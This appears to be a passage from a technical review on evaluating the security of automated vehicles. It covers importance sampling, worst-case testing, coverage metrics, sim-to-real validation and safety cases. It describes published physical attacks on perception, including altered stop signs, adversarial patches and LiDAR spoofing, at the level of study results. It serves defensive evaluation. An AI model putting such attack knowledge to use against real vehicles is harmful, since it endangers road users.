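### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Let *p(x)* be the probability of a disturbance in ordinary traffic and *q(x)* its probability in the altered simulation. The evaluator runs *n* tests from the altered simulation and calculates

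failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I* is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p/q* is the weight of the run.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes very hard in 1 run out of 1,000. The tested car crashes in 10% of those runs and never in the others, so the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator makes the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of the runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 then contain hard braking and about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so 50 crashes give an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 runs to be as precise.

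The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the evaluator overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a lorry sheds its load, which happens in 1 run out of 10,000. The true crash rate is then 2 in 10,000. If the altered simulation contains this event in only 1 run out of 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs won't include it, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In most of the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is 50 times too high. These errors cancel out when averaged over many evaluations, so the method is still mathematically unbiased.

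*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the altered distribution produces many more failures. Separate kinds of failure also make sampling inefficient, because a simple distribution that covers two of them may put many samples in the harmless region between them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) reduces this waste by sampling in the internal space of an invertible neural network, where the samples correspond more closely to the failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantees hold for a limited number of samples and, like the bound for 150 runs, include a confidence level.

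Long drives are also difficult to assess because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every decision the other drivers make. If 100 decisions each have a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5, the weight can range from less than 10⁻³⁰ to more than 10¹⁷, so a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

Feng and colleagues (2021) avoided this by changing fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. At each moment, their program takes each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make and multiplies how often ordinary drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The program adds up these products for each vehicle, and only the vehicle with the highest total may behave abnormally. That vehicle still follows its ordinary distribution of manoeuvres part of the time, in case the estimate is wrong.

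In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network that learns when to attack. They trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which left out more than 99% of the simulation steps. In all the comparisons below, testing stopped when the uncertainty fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

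| Study and tested car | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based driving model | 44 million | 87,000 | about 500 times |
| 2021, learned driving model | 141 million | 23,000 | about 6,000 times |
| Dense learning, simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Dense learning, real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
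| Dense learning, real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The real car ran Autoware and reacted to simulated vehicles around it. The gains also depend on the length of a test. For simulated trips of 25 km, the second method was about 940 times faster.

Producing more crashes in simulation doesn't by itself make an estimate more accurate. When Feng and colleagues collected training data using the attacks the network was currently learning, the simulated crash rate rose during training, but the final estimate was too low. They corrected this by collecting the data with a fixed mixture of manoeuvres.

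Subset simulation reaches a rare failure in stages, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. Suppose 1 run in 10 brings two cars within 10 m of each other, 1 in 10 of those brings them within 5 m, and so on for six stages, ending in a crash. The crash has a probability of 1 in a million, but no stage involves an event rarer than 1 in 10. The method works less well for a failure without near misses, such as an altered sign that the detector either recognises at once or never. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques, but the large number of scenario parameters was a key limitation.

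### What distribution does an adversary have?

All these estimates hold for the assumed distribution of traffic. The 2021 study took its distribution from recordings of daytime highway driving on dry roads, mostly in Michigan. In the later study, Feng and colleagues state that "unbiased" means agreement, on average, with tests in such ordinary traffic.

The weights largely remove a hostile driver's effect on the result, because a manoeuvre that ordinary drivers almost never make gets a weight near zero. In one of the later study's simulations, the altered traffic caused a crash in about 1 test in 300, compared with 1 in 6 million in ordinary traffic.

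The unweighted rate of 1 in 300 isn't the adversary's success rate either. The researchers designed this traffic to estimate the ordinary crash rate quickly, so most of the vehicles drive normally most of the time. Someone who only wanted to cause a crash would probably succeed more often.

An evaluator can avoid guessing the adversary's distribution by assuming the worst case, which puts all the probability on the most damaging disturbance. The evaluator then reports the lowest margin across all allowed disturbances or, if the car's behaviour varies between runs, the highest probability of failure. A search may miss the true minimum, and a proof may only establish a lower bound below it. If the lowest margin found is +4 m and the proof guarantees only that the margin is at least −1.5 m, the true worst case lies between the two, and the evaluator still doesn't know whether the car is safe.

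A worst-case margin depends on a single disturbance. Two cars may both have a worst-case margin of −2 m, even though one fails under one disturbance in a million and the other under half of all disturbances. The result also depends on which disturbances the evaluator allows. Permitting a tilt of 20 degrees instead of 15 may turn a pass into a failure.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues object in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that many critical tests unfairly reject a car for failing in situations that no car could handle. In the truck study, four of the nine collisions found by a second search method were unavoidable by the time the truck needed to brake at more than 7 m/s². But Li and colleagues are concerned with normal operating conditions and exclude malicious attacks. A security evaluation should report unavoidable crashes separately instead of discarding them, because preventing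 them may take slower driving or a different route rather than a better planner.

Game theory gives a less extreme answer when the car can vary its defence. Suppose a car has time to run only one of two protections on each approach. The table shows made-up probabilities that an attack succeeds.

| | Car compares detectors | Car checks the map |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that fools both detectors | 70% | 20% |
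| Pattern that fools one detector, plus a false satellite position | 10% | 60% |

If the car always compares detectors, the adversary uses the first attack and succeeds 70% of the time. If it always checks the map, the adversary uses the second attack and succeeds 60% of the time. But if the car chooses at random, comparing detectors on 40% of approaches and checking the map on the rest, either attack succeeds 40% of the time (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% for the first, and 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% for the second). No other mixture limits the adversary to less than 40%, so that is the value of the game. The adversary's best strategy is to use each attack half the time.

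Evaluators need a success rate for every pairing of attack and protection, and the value covers only the attacks in the table. A new attack that succeeded 80% of the time against both protections would raise the value to 80%. Choosing the protection at random also stops helping if the adversary can see which one is running before choosing an attack. The calculation assumes that the adversary wants exactly what the car is trying to prevent. Evaluators would have to model an adversary who wants the car to stop needlessly as a separate game, with its own table.

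### What coverage can claim

The European SUNRISE project developed a framework for assessing the safety of automated driving with test scenarios. Its metrics describe the scenarios more than the car. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) sort these metrics into six types. The last column of the table shows how each type applies to the altered stop sign.

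| Metric | What it describes | For the altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains everything the test needs | Does it give the sign's tilt, its pattern and the light? |
| Criticality | How dangerous the scenario is | How much room is left to brake? |
| Coverage | How much of the operational design domain the scenarios address | Which tilts, junctions and kinds of weather have a test? |
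| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ | Are 100 alterations really near-copies of one? |
| Exposure | How likely the scenario is on the road | How often does a car meet an altered sign? |
| Complexity | How hard the scenario is for a driver or an ADS | How many other road users are at the junction? |

De Gelder and colleagues classify existing coverage metrics by adopting a proposal that a useful metric should be a percentage that can realistically reach 100%. Kilometres driven fails this test because it has no upper limit. Another metric estimates the total space from how coverage grows as scenarios accumulate, and reaches 100% only with infinite data. Metrics that can reach 100% count predefined items, such as weather and road types, or the neurons in the car's networks that the tests activate.

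A coverage score of 100% may still leave most combinations untested. In the earlier search for a dangerous stop sign, 16 tilts and 21 percentages of covering could be combined in 336 ways, but 21 tests are enough to use each tilt and each percentage at least once. One of the metrics in the review measures coverage of each continuous parameter separately, so it would give those 21 tests a score of 100% even though they include only 6% of the combinations.

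Testing every point on a grid shows only whether the car passes at those points. To draw conclusions about the gaps between them, the evaluator needs to know how fast the margin can change. If the margin is at least +4 m at every whole degree of tilt and can't change by more than 3 m per degree, it is at least 2.5 m at any tilt in between. Without a known limit, a failure may lie between two successful tests, as InterFuser's merging collisions did.

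Li and colleagues argue that coverage also relies on determinacy, meaning that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one state will complete it when started from any state along the way. Many testers also assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight open-source autopilots that Li and colleagues tested don't satisfy these properties, so a covered region may still contain failures for those autopilots.

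De Gelder and colleagues note that a low score isn't always a fault, since a test set doesn't need to cover rain in a tunnel. They conclude that no single metric is enough for any of the six types, and that the types can conflict. For instance, highly critical scenarios are often rare, so a test set that represents normal driving will contain few of them.

Exposure is the hardest of the six to apply when there is an adversary. The framework allows it to be a weight in the safety argument, but this would give almost no weight to an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The review also describes counting the values of a scenario parameter as "reasonably foreseeable" if they fall in the range that contains 99% of the distribution, but an adversary can choose a value from the other 1%.

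### The adversary's effort

Expected effort comes closest to what a security engineer wants to know. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *r*, an adversary needs 1/*r* attempts on average. Multiplying this by the time or money each attempt takes gives the expected effort. Feasibility ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 rely on expert judgement to estimate this effort, whereas a simulated search can at least measure it for one kind of adversary.

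The average number of attempts can obscure how quickly some adversaries succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, an adversary needs 200 attempts on average, but one adversary in ten succeeds within about 21. If 50 people try independently, the first success comes after four or five attempts each, on average, and whoever succeeds can publish the result.

The effort also depends on how well the simulated adversary searches. Before their main experiments, Warner and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing with 15 combinations of settings. With the default learning rate, which determines how strongly the program adjusts after each result, 96% of the runs ended in a collision. With a rate about three times or one-sixth as high, 3% did. An evaluator who had tried only the higher or only the lower rate would have concluded that the truck was much harder to attack.

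The researchers also report that cloud computing cost about 2 cents per collision for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for the second method. These are costs to a tester who already has the planner and a trained search program. An outsider would first have to obtain the planner, or a good substitute, and then find a way to cause the same perception errors on a real road. But most of this effort is needed only once. When the researchers moved the cut-in distance by 5 m in either direction, the trained program caused a collision in all 200 runs without further training.

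For a decision about a particular threat, the most useful number is therefore the chance that a stated adversary succeeds within a stated budget. For protections A and B, it would look like this:

| Adversary | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A, random alterations | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Against B, random alterations | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Against B, strongest alteration first | 100% | 100% | 100% |

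B looks better under random attacks, but the last row shows why the manufacturer shouldn't rely on that comparison. Each row should also have a confidence bound, which the evaluator can calculate by repeating the whole search independently, rather than by counting the runs within one search. If someone invents a better way to search, the evaluator has to add a row, even though the car hasn't changed.

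## Do results from simulation hold for real vehicles?

Researchers have measured most attack success rates on a single component, in a simulator or on open-source driving software. A commercial vehicle on a real road may respond differently. Some differences make attacks look more dangerous than they are, and others hide dangers.

### From a fooled detector to an unsafe car

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, surveyed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021. Of the 63 attacks and defences in those papers, 47 (74.6%) were tested only on the component concerned. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% of the work included a test of the whole driving system. By contrast, all the drone attacks in a comparable survey were tested on the whole system. One reason is that a suitable automated car costs about $250,000.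 In 2026, *AD²* still described closed-loop tests as rare in research on attacks.

Testing the detector alone leaves out the tracker, which keeps a record of each detected object and deletes that record only after the detector has missed the object for some time. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that fooling the detector 98% of the time may still not affect the tracker.

PASS is an open platform for testing attacks and defenses on the whole driving loop. It connects a simulator to a complete driving system, such as Apollo or Autoware, or to a simpler pipeline with interchangeable parts. The simulator sends sensor data to the driving system, which sends back driving commands. A researcher can add an attack by placing an altered object in the scene, changing the sensor data before it reaches the driving system, or replacing part of the software. PASS records how often the detector fails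 and whether the car crashes or breaks a traffic rule.

Shen and colleagues used PASS to repeat three published attacks that hide a stop sign. None of the original studies had tested a whole driving system. The simulated car approached the sign under 45 conditions, which combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

| Attack | Effect on the detector | Effect on the car |
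|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Missed the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m | Crossed the stop line only at 10 mph |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | Missed the sign in 50 frames in a row at 10 mph | Never crossed the line |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | Missed the sign in 50 frames in a row at 10 mph | Never crossed the line |

The attacks worked best at close range, but by then the detector had already recognised the sign and the tracker had stored it. A car at a constant 10 mph takes 2.2 seconds to cover the last 10 m, compared with 0.7 seconds at 30 mph, so the attack has three times as long to make the tracker drop the sign at the lower speed.

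These results don't show that tracking makes a car secure, because the three attacks weren't designed to defeat a tracker. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams designed patches to hide a truck from a simulated car. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but failed against the tracker. A few other patches fooled the detector for long enough to make the car crash. Engineers could make the tracker keep tracking objects for longer after the detector loses them, but it would then do the same for false objects, which would help an adversary who wants the car to stop needlessly.

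Other driving functions may have less protection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Whether a sensor attack causes a crash also depends on the rest of the system. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how each attack leads to its consequences. For example, an attack that removes an object from LiDAR data can lead to a collision if the car relies mainly on LiDAR, the attack is nearly continuous, and it takes effect close to a moving object. An evaluator who has tested only the LiDAR detector still has to check each of these conditions.

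### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether failures found in simulation recur with a real car. They made a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. Their Scenic program describes a car turning right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. It varies when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car ran Apollo, and the safety property required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated this property.

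The researchers selected seven cases to repeat on the track, with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Cases F1 and F2 were unsafe in simulation. M1 to M3 were safe, but small changes to their parameters made them unsafe. S1 and S2 were safe and stayed safe under similar changes. Each margin below is the smallest distance in the run minus 2.5 m.

| Case | Margin in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Range of margins on the track |
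|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 m | 2 of 4 | −0.44 to +3.69 m |
| F2 | −0.59 m | 3 of 4 | −0.92 to +0.74 m |
| M1 | +1.55 m | 0 of 2 | +4.70 to +5.39 m |
| M2 | +2.28 m | 0 of 5 | +0.90 to +11.88 m |
| M3 | +3.35 m | 1 of 3 | −0.56 to +3.86 m |
| S1 | +2.95 m | 0 of 3 | +0.29 to +6.00 m |
| S2 | +3.45 m | 0 of 2 | +3.86 to +6.50 m |

The cases that were unsafe in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision. Those that were safe in simulation led to safe behaviour in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). Simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day to complete about 25 runs, so a tester who picked cases at random might have spent the whole day without seeing a failure.

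The percentages are much less certain than they look. Even if all eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, given 5 out of 8, would be 24% to 91%. The runs repeat only two cases, so they may not be independent.

The margin in a single simulation did not reliably predict the margin on the track. M3 had the second-highest simulated margin of the seven cases, yet the real car came very close to hitting the dummy in one run. The unsafe cases near M3 were a better sign of this risk than its own margin. In the other six cases, the average margin was higher on the track than in simulation, so the simulator mostly underestimated the car's safety.

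To measure the simulator's error more directly, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual movements from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two paths in position or time. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4. If this deviation had a known limit, an evaluator could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the track, but only if the simulated margin were large enough to cover the deviation. The largest margin in the seven cases was 3.45 m, and the researchers conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for such guarantees.

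The researchers suggest several reasons for the differences. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope precisely. A person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which can change the timing of its decisions.

A failure that recurs on the track may have a different cause there. Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between waiting for the pedestrian dummy and driving on. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the dummy would move around the car. The sixth ended in a collision after Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. If the simulated car failed because of its planner, correcting the planner might not have prevented the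 collision on the track.

The hesitating pedestrian wasn't an attack. Attacks on cameras may depend on much finer details, such as how a printed colour looks in sunlight, and there is less evidence on whether their results hold for real vehicles. PARAPET's three altered signs ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real car, but three signs are too few to establish a pattern. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage, developed in the CARLA simulator, on a 1:18 scale model of a car. The camouflage fooled three families of vision models in 66% to 73% of attempts, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the decline mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and the physical set-up, so the result doesn't show how much success the camouflage would have lost if the scenes had matched.

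### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another. It may reproduce braking distances well but render road signs badly, in which case it can test a planner but not a camera-based detector. Validation therefore has to start with the decision that the simulator will support. For the altered stop sign, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

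1. State the claim and its limits, for example that the car recognises the sign at least 27 m before the line, in daylight, with up to 15 degrees of tilt and up to 20% of the face covered.
2. Choose alterations from across this range, and measure the recognition distance for each one in the simulator and on a track.
3. Calculate the simulator's average error and how much the error varies.
4. Tighten the requirement in simulation to allow for both.

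Suppose the recognition distance for 20 signs is on average 2 m longer in the simulator than on the track, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The evaluator could then raise the requirement in simulation from 27 m to 32 m, adding 2 m for the average error and 3 m (two standard deviations) for its variation. A car that recognises a simulated sign at 30 m would fail, although it exceeds the original requirement by 3 m. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison if the simulator, the camera or the detector changes.

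Shen and colleagues instead validated their simulator by comparing the detector's results for the ShapeShifter sign in simulation with those from 20 real drives. They found an average correlation of 0.75, which they consider sufficient for evaluating attacks. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the simulated car recognised every sign exactly 10 m too early, the correlation between simulated and real recognition distances would be 1, yet some cars that stop in simulation would run the real sign. The comparison also covers only one attack and only the detector, so it can't confirm that the simulated car brakes like a real one.

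They also argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because a practical attack or protection should work in different environments, and the simulator is another environment. This is reasonable for protections, since a manufacturer shouldn't rely on one that works only in one kind of scene. The argument is weaker for attacks, because an adversary needs to succeed only on the real road, so an attack that fails in the simulator may still be practical.

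An inaccurate simulator can cause what Li and colleagues call false rejection and false acceptance. If it models the brakes as weaker than they are, cars that would have stopped in time will fail the test, and if it models them as stronger, cars that wouldn't have stopped in time will pass. Li and colleagues also warn that a test can be too easy to show anything. If a car reaches a green light in time to pass without changing its speed, an evaluator can't tell careful driving from reckless driving. Validating a simulator with only such tests has the same weakness, because its results will match those from the track regardless of its errors.

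### When a search exploits the simulator's errors

Errors in simulated margins can matter little when the margins are averaged but seriously affect a search for the lowest one. Such a search favours disturbances for which the simulation greatly underestimates the true margin.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible alterations, and the true margin is +6 m for all of them. The simulator's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. The average of the 1,000 simulated margins will almost certainly be within 0.2 m of the truth. But the lowest will typically be about −0.5 m, and there is a 74% chance that at least one is negative. If one is, the evaluator would report a successful attack that doesn't exist.

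In practice, a simulator's errors are usually correlated. If it renders signs too dark at a certain angle, all alterations near that angle will look more effective than they are. An optimiser can then move towards the error step by step, as it would towards a real weakness, and may reach it within a few dozen simulations. The problem gets worse with more parameters. A program that adjusts thousands of colours in a patch can fit the pattern to details of the simulated camera that no printer or real camera would reproduce.

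This kind of mistake is fairly easy to discover, because the evaluator can print the sign and drive past it. First, they can vary the alteration slightly or repeat the test in a simulator that the search didn't use. *MetAdv* (2025), a testing platform that connects simulated scenes to physical vehicles, already uses two renderers, a differentiable one for the altered surfaces and CARLA's own for the unaltered background. An evaluator could also draw the finished pattern with CARLA's renderer to check that its effect doesn't depend on the differentiable one.

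Errors in the other direction are harder to discover. If a dangerous alteration has a true margin of −1 m and the simulator adds 3 m, the margin appears to be +2 m. The search will move on to alterations that look worse, and nobody will print this one for a track test. Evaluators should therefore also test some apparently safe cases on the track. Fremont and colleagues did so in 15 of their 23 runs, which is how they discovered the near miss in M3.

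Validation on randomly chosen signs can't rule out either kind of error, because the simulator may be accurate on all twenty random signs but inaccurate on the signs the search selects. The evaluator should therefore also measure the simulator's error on signs the search selected, and report it separately.

### Simulators learned from driving data

In a conventional simulator, people design the streets and write the rules for how light and vehicles behave. Learned simulators get much of this from recordings of real drives. Some reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and show it from new camera positions. Others, known as world models, generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's commands. Learned simulators can produce more realistic images than conventional ones, which reduces one source of error.

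A simulator that produces realistic images may still respond incorrectly to something that was missing from its training data. A world model trained on thousands of ordinary stop signs and no altered ones may gradually turn an altered sign into an ordinary one. The simulated car would then stop, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. The model could also add small flaws to the sign that confuse the detector and make the attack look stronger than it is.

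Learned models of traffic have already shown this kind of tendency. For example, Zeng and colleagues tried to steer a diffusion model towards dangerous traffic and failed. An image model may treat unusual signs the same way, although their experiment didn't test images.

A successful attack can also move the car to places that the simulator's source recordings barely cover. If the recording vehicles always stayed in their lane, the simulator has to extrapolate what the cameras would see from outside it. The simulation may therefore be least reliable just after an attack has started to work. If the driving software was trained on the same recordings, it and the simulator may lack the same rare situations, and testing the software in the simulator wouldn't reveal the gap.

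An evaluator can test a learned simulator by recording some altered signs on a track, keeping the recordings out of the training data, and comparing the detector's responses to the real and simulated versions. Similar responses would support using the simulator for similar alterations, but not for a new kind of attack, such as a laser aimed at the camera. The evaluator can also use the learned simulator for only the background and insert the altered sign with a conventional rendering program. This ensures that the sign has the intended pattern, but the evaluator still has to check that its lighting and sharpness match a real photograph.

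### From research software to commercial vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system for classifying traffic signs. The altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in a car under real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the system's parameters.

Later tests suggest that such success is unusual. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Only 2 of 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with a 51.6% success rate in the original papers.

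They identify "spatial memorization" as a possible major factor, and found it in three of the four car models. Once such a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed that place, so an attack has to hide the sign in practically every frame of the approach. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it has a 0.5% chance of hiding the sign in 50 frames in a row. Successive frames aren't independent, so the real chance is probably higher, but the success rate per frame is still a poor guide to whether the car will miss the sign.

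The same memory can help an adversary who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a single detection were enough, a false sign that fooled the detector in 10% of independent frames would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding within 50 frames. Wang and colleagues propose new success metrics that account for this memory and measure an attack's effect on the whole recognition system instead of on single frames.

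Driving speed also has a different effect with this kind of memory. In the PASS tests, slow driving helped the attack because the tracker dropped the sign after a while. A car that stores the sign's location needs to recognise the sign only once, so slow driving hurts the attack by giving the car more frames in which to do so. Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph, so their tests may underestimate how well hiding attacks work at normal speeds. They also made only three runs for each combination. If runs are independent, an attack that works 30% of the time would fail in all three about a third of the time.

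Memory may not explain the whole difference. The commercial detectors may also differ from the research models the attacks were designed for, and an outsider can't switch off the memory to measure its effect. A manufacturer could do this and also check whether a software update has changed the result.

Tests of LiDAR attacks have also moved to real vehicles, but often with research software. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to send false signals to LiDAR sensors on ground vehicles. This caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular localisation algorithms tested. A commercial car may also use satellite signals, cameras and wheel sensors to work out its position. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* therefore treats such attacks as effective only when LiDAR dominates the combined estimate. The 4.2 m error is good evidence that the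 algorithms are vulnerable, but it does not reliably indicate how far a commercial car would leave its path.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested attacks that make an object disappear from LiDAR data. They used a research vehicle with a commercially available LiDAR sensor and the open-source software Autoware. For safety, a licensed driver drove the vehicle at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. A car at that speed needs about 0.2 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², compared with 28 m at 60 km/h. To cause a crash at 60 km/h, an attacker would have to hide the object from much further away, but the car would have far less time to recover if the attack briefly failed.

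## How does the evidence support a safety case or an approval?

An assurance case connects results such as search logs and theorems to the decision about whether a car may go on sale, because those results don't settle it by themselves. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) builds the case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that its developers want others to accept, and a claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. Evidence can be a test result, a proof or a record of how the developers worked. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

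### A case for the stop sign

"The car is adequately secure against altered stop signs" is too vague for any test to support or refute. The developers therefore start by replacing it with a precise claim, a step that Bloomfield and colleagues call concretion. They then divide the precise claim into parts that evidence can address directly, and add side claims to justify each step. For a car that needs 27 m to stop, the case could look like this:

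- Main claim: on a dry road, at up to 15 m/s, the car stops before the line even if an adversary has altered the sign in any way that the threat model allows.
  - Recognition claim: the car recognises every such sign at least 27 m before the line.
  - Stopping claim: a car that recognises the sign by then stops in time.
- Side claim about the threat: the threat model includes the alterations that a real adversary is likely to use.
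- Side claim about the simulator: recognition distances in simulation match those on the road to within a stated error.

| Evidence | What it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A search that found no successful alteration | The recognition claim, but only weakly | A better search might succeed |
| 150 random runs without a failure, using signs with ordinary dirt and damage | A separate claim: such signs cause a failure in fewer than 2% of approaches, with 95% confidence | An adversary doesn't choose alterations at random |
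| A proof about the planner and brakes | The stopping claim | The brakes may be weaker than assumed, or the code may differ from the model |
| Track tests, including signs that the search selected | The side claim about the simulator | The simulator may be wrong about other kinds of alteration |

The random runs are the easiest evidence to put under the wrong claim. If the developers put them under the recognition claim, the safety case appears to contain a measured failure rate for attacks, although the runs only measured the failure rate for dirt.

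The side claim about the threat depends on expert judgement and published attacks, and nothing in the table supports it. In the PARAPET study, a pattern designed to fool both detectors lay outside the search space, so more searching would not have found it. Bloomfield and colleagues see a similar gap in robustness certificates for images, since an adversary can cover the sign.

They also examined the code of YOLO, the detector family that includes the second detector in the stop-sign study. In many places the code didn't check its input, so it could load incorrect but plausible network weights. A safety case based only on the network's accuracy would miss this flaw.

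### Safety cases and security cases

Car manufacturers know safety cases because ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, requires them. Security cases came later, and different specialists wrote them. Safety and security evidence also become outdated for different reasons. A brake valve's measured failure rate stays valid as long as the valve and its use don't change, but evidence that nobody can defeat a detector may lose its value the day someone publishes a new attack.

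*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) identifies 13 ways manufacturers could use security cases, based on a workshop, a survey and interviews with industrial partners. These uses span the whole life of a vehicle and involve many different jobs. The partners also found 13 regulations, standards and guides from the EU, the US and China that required a security case or would be easier to satisfy with one.

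The research literature offered many ways to build such a case, but Mohamad found none that accounted for the industry's actual constraints. The literature also paid little attention to checking the quality of the cases, which is a serious omission because a case can look complete even when a branch of its argument is missing.

Mohamad's own method, CASCADE, builds quality checks into the case and organises the argument around assets (things of value to the organisation or system). Security experts at one large manufacturer judged that it would fit into their development process. Their judgment is evidence that a company could use the method, but it doesn't show that the resulting cars resist attacks better. Because the argument starts from assets, a manufacturer that lists only its own components and data may never consider the altered sign, which belongs to the road authority. Listing "correct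 recognition of road signs" as an asset would solve this.

The simplest way to connect the safety and security cases is to add a claim to the safety case that no attack within the threat model can cause a hazard, and to cite the security case for support. But a security case about protecting data and components may not address that claim. A more thorough way is to ask how an adversary could make each claim in the safety case false. Suppose the safety engineers claim that two detectors rarely miss the same sign, based on results from 10,000 ordinary signs. Those results are good evidence about ordinary problems such as dirt, but an adversary can design a pattern to fool both detectors, so the claim needs further evidence or a narrower scope.

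The safety engineers should check the security measures too, because a protection may cause dangerous stops.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a joint case of this kind, supported by PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. They warn that developers of new vehicles often get the functions working first and add security later, when meeting the security requirements may require a different architecture.

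### What the UN rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cybersecurity, mainly requires manufacturers to follow a process. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and test whether its security measures work. The approval authority then tests a sample of these measures, mainly to verify that the manufacturer has implemented what it documented. The main requirements set no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and explains them to the others through a shared database.

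Whether the regulation covers an altered stop sign is debatable. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A false satellite signal fits this definition fairly well because it acts directly on a receiver. An altered sign changes only the scene the camera records. A strict authority could still treat it as a threat to the camera's function, but a manufacturer could argue that no component was attacked.

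The UN rules on automated driving systems mainly require a safety argument and a process for managing safety. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's vendor article *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), the rules come in two forms with the same technical content. Countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, while UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, will let them recognise one another's approvals.

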